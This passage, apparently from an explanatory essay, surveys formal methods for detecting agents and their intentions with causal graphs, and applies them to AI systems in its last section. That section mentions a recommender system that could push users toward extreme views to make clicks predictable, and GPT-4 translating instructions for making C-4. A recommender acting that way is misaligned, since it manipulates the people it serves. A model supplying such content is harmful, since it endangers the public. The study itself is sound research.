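To represent a change of rule, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a partner called its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's position is p, the mechanism of finding the cheese is q, and the mechanism of the choice is the mouse's own rule. In a mechanised causal graph, arrows can also run between mechanisms:

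slipperiness of the floor → mouse's rule ← usual location of the cheese

To test for one of these arrows, an experimenter changes one mechanism, holds everything else fixed and sees whether the mouse's rule changes. The change has to last for many trials so the mouse can notice it, and the experimenter records the rule once the mouse has stopped learning. Pushing the mouse left in a single trial wouldn't work, because it has already settled on a rule by then.

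Causal researchers often assume that mechanisms don't respond to one another. For example, the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same in flat and mountainous countries. The mouse's rule violates this assumption, much as the person at the heater violates the Markov condition. Both approaches therefore detect an agent by finding a dependence that an ordinary causal model rules out.

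The mouse adjusts to the ice only because it wants the cheese. To separate what an agent wants from what it needs along the way, Kenton and colleagues look for "terminal" arrows. An arrow from the mechanism of some variable W to the mouse's rule is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- The rule still responds to the mechanism of W when W no longer affects anything further along the graph.
- The rule stops responding when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything.

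The arrow from the cheese meets both conditions. It meets the first because finding the cheese has no further effects in the graph to cut. It meets the second because, if the ice carried the mouse to a random side whatever it chose, the mouse would have no reason to care where the cheese was. The arrow from the ice fails the first condition, because the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if the experimenter handed out cheese regardless of where the mouse stood.

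The second condition excludes responses that have nothing to do with consequences. Suppose colder ice numbed one of the mouse's paws and made it veer left. It would still veer left when its choice made no difference to where it ended up, so the arrow wouldn't be terminal.

The algorithm labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and as a utility if one leaves it. In the example, the mouse's choice is a decision and finding the cheese is its utility, so one procedure both detects the agent and identifies its goal. But the labels don't show whether the mouse likes cheese. A mouse that feared cheese would change its rule in the same experiments and get the same labels, although it would run the other way.

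### A heater that cools the room

None of the experiments on the heater data could distinguish a person from a thermostat. Kenton and colleagues describe one that can, which is to alter the heater so that it cools the room:

| What controls the heater | Collider test, if the graph omits the controller | After the heater starts to cool the room |
|---|---|---|
| Person who wants to be warm | Finds a dependence | Stops using it in cold weather |
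| Thermostat | Finds a dependence | Still turns it on when the room is cold |
| Roof sensor | Finds a dependence | Still turns it on in bad weather |
| Caretaker told to run it in the rain | Finds a dependence | Still runs it in the rain |

Unlike the collider test, the altered heater gives the same result whether or not the investigator's graph already includes the device.

But Kenton and colleagues point out that the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known that heaters cool rooms. They therefore count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent, and by the same reasoning a roof sensor together with its electrician would be one. They consider this an insight, because simple agents often get their goals from whatever made them. Someone testing whether a person is turning on the heater would then have to decide in advance how long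 to wait, because a person would adapt within days, while a thermostat would keep behaving the same way until somebody replaced it.

By this standard, the agent in Compagno and Zennaro's simulation is only a device, because nothing in the model would change the agent's rule if the heater began to cool the room. Compagno and Zennaro assume that the agent knows the causal graph, but the graph has the same arrow from heater to temperature whether the heater warms or cools the room.

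### Experiments in place of records

The collider test needs a reliable graph of the system without an agent, but it works on ordinary records. Kenton and colleagues' method finds the arrows by experiment, so the investigator only has to know the variables, but must also be able to change each mechanism and make sure that any agent notices. The mouse example has three variables and three mechanisms, which gives 30 possible arrows to check, each with the other four variables and mechanisms held fixed. Rewiring a heater is easy, but nobody can change how the weather affects a house in general. Kenton and colleagues leave detecting agents from passive records to future work.

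They prove that their labels are correct under several assumptions, including that every agent follows the best rule in every situation. Even then, the experimenter has to make large enough changes. If the cheese is on the right in 60% of trials instead of 90%, going right is still better, so the mouse keeps its rule.

The labels also depend on which variables the investigator includes. If the graph omits the cheese, the algorithm will label the mouse's position as its goal. The algorithm fails in some cases with several agents. It separates agents by their goals, so it treats a robot and the person it assists as one agent if they share a utility. It also misses somebody who waters a neighbour's plants only so that the neighbour will feed their cat in return, because watering the plants makes no difference to the cat while the experimenter holds the neighbour's rule fixed.

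### Burning a garage for the insurance

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, concentrate on the second question of teleological inference, which of an action's effects the agent intends. In their first example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car:

insurance money ← fire → destruction of Alice's car

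In the simplest version of their definition, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. If the insurer paid Bob without a fire, he would leave the garage alone. If Alice were about to scrap her car anyway, Bob would still burn the garage. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

Suppose the money is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 4 and he doesn't care about the car. The fire is then worth 6 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the money is guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 10, which is at least as good as the fire. If the car's destruction is guaranteed, doing nothing is still worth 0.

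In slightly simplified symbols, the condition is

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y as under π]

Here π is the agent's actual policy, π′ is an alternative, and E[U] is expected utility. Y is a set of effects, which keep the values they would have had under π even though the agent follows π′. The agent intends the effects in Y if the inequality holds for Y but not for any smaller set. The inequality is 6 ≤ 10 for the money, which is true, and 6 ≤ 0 for the car, which is false. Guaranteeing both effects would also satisfy it, but the money alone is enough, so the larger set doesn't count.

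Like a structural final model, this comparison uses two copies of the world with the same noise, but it uses them in the opposite direction. Ward and colleagues consider an alternative action and give it the effects from the copy in which the agent acted as it did. In a structural final model, the actual action depends on the copy in which the agent did nothing.

The full definition also allows the guarantee to hold for only some values of the noise. For example, suppose a spy signals to enemy submarines to lead them into minefields. If a signal doesn't arrive but a submarine enters a minefield by chance, the spy wanted this outcome but didn't intentionally cause it, since it would have happened whatever the spy did.

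Compagno and Zennaro cite Ward and colleagues among those who add decision and utility variables to a causal model, and they object that representing intentions by variables creates loops. But Ward and colleagues' graphs have no loops by definition. An arrow runs from the insurance money to Bob's utility, and none runs back to the fire. A more serious limitation is that whoever draws this graph must already know what Bob cares about. The definition specifies what it means for Bob to intend something, but it doesn't give an investigator a way to find out what he intends.

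### Reasons that add up

The athlete who would train for fitness alone or for medals alone was a problem for the fork test. If fitness and medals are worth 3 each and the effort of training subtracts 2, training is worth 4. Staying at home is worth only 3 if one of them is guaranteed, but 6 if both are. The smallest set that satisfies the inequality therefore contains both effects, so she intends both.

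The minimal set comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They need it for the case of Louis, who plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Louis wants both of them dead, and would plant the bomb to kill either one alone. If we asked only whether he would still plant it if one of the deaths were going to happen anyway, we would have to conclude that he intended to kill neither.

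Ward and colleagues give a similar example in which Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to save tax. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 and the donation costs 5, so donating is worth 7. If she were guaranteed one benefit without donating, keeping the money would be worth only 4, but with any two guaranteed it would be worth 8. Each benefit belongs to a pair that is just enough to make keeping the money better, so she intends all three. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which also comes with the donation.

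The definition is stricter about side effects that the agent welcomes. If Bob would enjoy destroying Alice's car and values that at 3, the fire is worth 9 to him. The guaranteed money is worth 10, which is still enough to stop him from burning the garage, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. He would intend it only if he were willing to burn the garage just to destroy the car, or if the money alone weren't a good enough reason. That seems about right when destroying the car is only a bonus.

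An agent's intentions can also depend on which alternative the action is compared with. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could have taken another job that paid the same and would have pleased his parents. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with the other job he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way.

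Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner distinguish intending to *affect* a variable from intending a particular *outcome*. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the operation goes wrong, the surgeon didn't intend the patient's death. So they add, roughly, that an intended outcome must be the best one that the action could lead to. Ward and colleagues object that this is too strict. If the operation might bring either a complete cure or five more years of life, only the cure would count as intended, although the prospect of five more years might be why the surgeon operates. The condition can also count an outcome as intended when the agent has no influence over it, as long as it is the best possible.

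### Inferring the intention from behaviour

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition, which doesn't require the investigator to know the agent's utilities or beliefs. Let M be the actual situation, and let M(Y) be the same situation with the effects in Y guaranteed. Γ stands for the policy that the agent adopts in a given situation. The agent behaviourally intends the effects in a minimal set Y if

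Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M(Y))

So Bob intends to get the money if he would stop burning his garage once somebody guaranteed that he would get it.

Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent maximises expected utility in every version of the situation and keeps its original policy only when that is strictly better than the alternative. Under the second condition, Bob would have to do nothing if a guaranteed payment made burning the garage and doing nothing equally good. The main step of the proof is that guaranteeing the effects the fire would have had anyway doesn't change the fire's expected utility. So if Bob then chooses not to burn the garage, doing nothing must have become at least as good, which is what the original definition requires.

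The proof also assumes that the agent switches to one of the alternatives included in the original definition. This assumption fails in one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples. Daniel can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, or another that supports two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him and either programme costs 1 to run, so he chooses the first, which is worth 8. If somebody guaranteed the five schools, he would switch to the second programme, which would then be worth 9. If somebody guaranteed the four clinics, he would keep the first. The behavioural definition therefore implies that he intends to support only schools. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this result by comparing his choice only with doing nothing. Doing nothing would be worth 5 if the schools were guaranteed, 4 if the clinics were, and 9 if both were. Only the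 last is better than 8, so he intends to support both.

The behavioural definition can also disagree with the fork test, which lets an experimenter fix an effect at any value. Compagno and Zennaro's simulated smoker smokes whenever pleasure would be above 1 anyway. If somebody guaranteed the agent exactly the pleasure it now gets on each occasion, it would smoke on the same occasions, so by the behavioural definition it doesn't smoke for pleasure. The fork test identifies pleasure as the goal, because the agent stops smoking when an experimenter fixes pleasure at 0. Ward and colleagues' approach seems to give the better answer, since this agent smokes only when the pleasure is already there.

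### Agents who act against their own preferences

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that an agent maximises expected utility, and use this to work out what the agent would have done if the action had made no difference to an outcome. Compagno and Zennaro reject this assumption because, they say, people almost never act rationally.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents maximise utility, but they allow agents to have any preferences. Somebody who values lung damage and smokes to get it is maximising utility. The assumption does exclude people who act against their preferences, such as a smoker who would rather quit but lights up out of habit. Compagno and Zennaro are right that we can find out by experiment what such a person responds to without assuming that the response makes sense.

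The drawback is that an investigator then can't tell an intended effect from one the agent puts up with. For example, the smoker who values the pleasure of a cigarette at 5 and the damage at −3 responds to both. An investigator who knows these utilities can tell the two effects apart. Smoking is worth 2. If the pleasure is guaranteed, not smoking is worth 5, which is better than smoking, so the smoker intends the pleasure. If the damage is guaranteed, not smoking is worth −3, which is still worse than smoking, so the smoker doesn't intend the damage.

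### Acting on a false picture of the world

Intentions depend on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues discuss an example in which a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The true graph has one variable for the pedestrian and the uncle, but the man's own graph has two, and he wanted only his uncle dead. Ward and colleagues apply their main definition to the agent's own graph, so he didn't intentionally kill his uncle. The same approach can represent the man who performs magic rites for his health, because his own graph can include an arrow from the rites to his health that the true graph lacks.

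Compagno and Zennaro accept that for more complex or controversial systems, an investigator would have to consider what the agent knows and believes. For this they refer to *Intents in Actions* (Halpern and Friedenberg, 2025), a paper from a conference on AI and law.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent an agent's beliefs as probabilities over possible causal models. For judging blame, however, they let an investigator use the probabilities the agent *should* have had. A doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings may believe it is harmless. The doctor doesn't intend to harm the patient, but is still to blame.

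The law sometimes treats foreseen side effects as intended. Somebody who blows up a plane to collect the insurance may not want the passengers to die, but can still count as a murderer because their deaths are almost certain. Ward and colleagues' definition excludes such effects, as it does Alice's car. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) broadens Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to cover them. In logic, *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that a logic of intention must not imply that people intend everything that follows from what they intend, since this would make side effects intended.

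### Intention as a matter of degree

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, try to recognise intentional action without utilities, beliefs or even a list of possible goals. Drawing on neuroscience, they propose five statistical measures, and treat an action as more intentional the more of these conditions it meets:

- Conflict: the agent's surroundings leave it uncertain what the agent will do.
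- Control: the agent acts despite cues that made the action less likely.
- Memory: past actions help to predict the next one.
- Endogeny: no single event in the surroundings predicts the next action.
- Complexity: events predict the action when taken together, beyond what they predict separately.

No single measure is enough. Somebody who decides everything by throwing a die scores high on conflict, for instance, but isn't choosing intentionally.

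If the heater stays off until somebody turns it on, the weather alone predicts the action perfectly, so the person scores zero on conflict and fails on endogeny. The approach would therefore make the agent that the collider test detects most easily look like a reflex. It gives a high complexity score to the person who keeps the stairwell dark, whom pairwise collider tests miss.

Pandžić and colleagues haven't tested their measures yet. They expect agents that plan ahead to score highest and random agents to score low on endogeny. But no event predicts what a random agent will do, so by their formula it should score high on endogeny. They criticise Kenton and colleagues' algorithm because the goals it finds depend on which variables the investigator chooses. They acknowledge that their own method requires somebody to decide where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, which is a related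 difficulty.

### Recommender systems, games and language models

Kenton and colleagues developed their method mainly to avoid mistakes in analysing AI systems. One case concerns software that recommends content. It could push users towards extreme views to make their clicks more predictable. Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding it for the clicks a model of the user predicts rather than for actual clicks. In their graph, the reward doesn't depend on how the user's opinions change, so they concluded that the system would have no incentive to change them.

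Kenton and colleagues show that this depends on where the model of the user comes from. If developers fit it to data about past users, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predicted clicks, and therefore what the system recommends. The ordinary causal graph is the same either way, so only the arrows between mechanisms show whether the system adapts to its influence on people.

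Ward and colleagues applied their behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so by Ward and colleagues' definition it had never intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped running to the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the same definition it did intend to get the coin. Kenton and colleagues would usually attribute agency here to the training process and not to the trained program, whose rule no longer changes.

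Ward and colleagues also tried the definition on GPT-4, at that time one of OpenAI's leading language models. They added a sentence to a prompt to guarantee some outcome, and checked whether the model's reply changed:

| Situation | Original reply | What the user adds or says instead | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| User may be having a heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin | Get emergency help | An ambulance is on its way | Chew an aspirin |
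| GPT-4's task is to make the user say "banana" | Hints at a yellow fruit | "Banana" | Stops hinting |
| GPT-4's task is to make the user say "banana" | Hints at a yellow fruit | "Apple" | Keeps hinting |
| User wants a translation of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive | Translates them | The user already knows how to make C-4 | Refuses |

The first three rows give sensible results. The model intended the user to get emergency help and to say "banana", but not to say "apple". Taken literally, the last row implies that the model intended the user to learn how to make an explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user mentioned it, or that this mention made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm.

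On either explanation, the added sentence changed more than the user's knowledge, so it wasn't a true intervention. A language model can treat any part of its prompt as evidence about the rest, as the tactical bomber does when imagining that nobody died. Ward and colleagues could have separated the two effects by mentioning C-4 in both versions of the prompt and changing only what the user knows.

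Compagno and Zennaro hope their methods will help uncover the aims of AI systems, an approach they call "teleological interpretability". They contrast it with mechanistic interpretability, which studies the calculations inside a system. They also suggest using agent detection in computer security, for example to find out whether somebody is probing the services on a network, but they haven't tested either use.

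Networks would be a hard case for the collider test, because they are full of automatic controls. Suppose a website's response time depends on the number of visitors and the number of servers running. Many sites use software that starts more servers when responses slow down, which makes the number of servers depend on the number of visitors. An investigator who didn't know about this software would find the same pattern as with the heater, even if no intruder were on the network.
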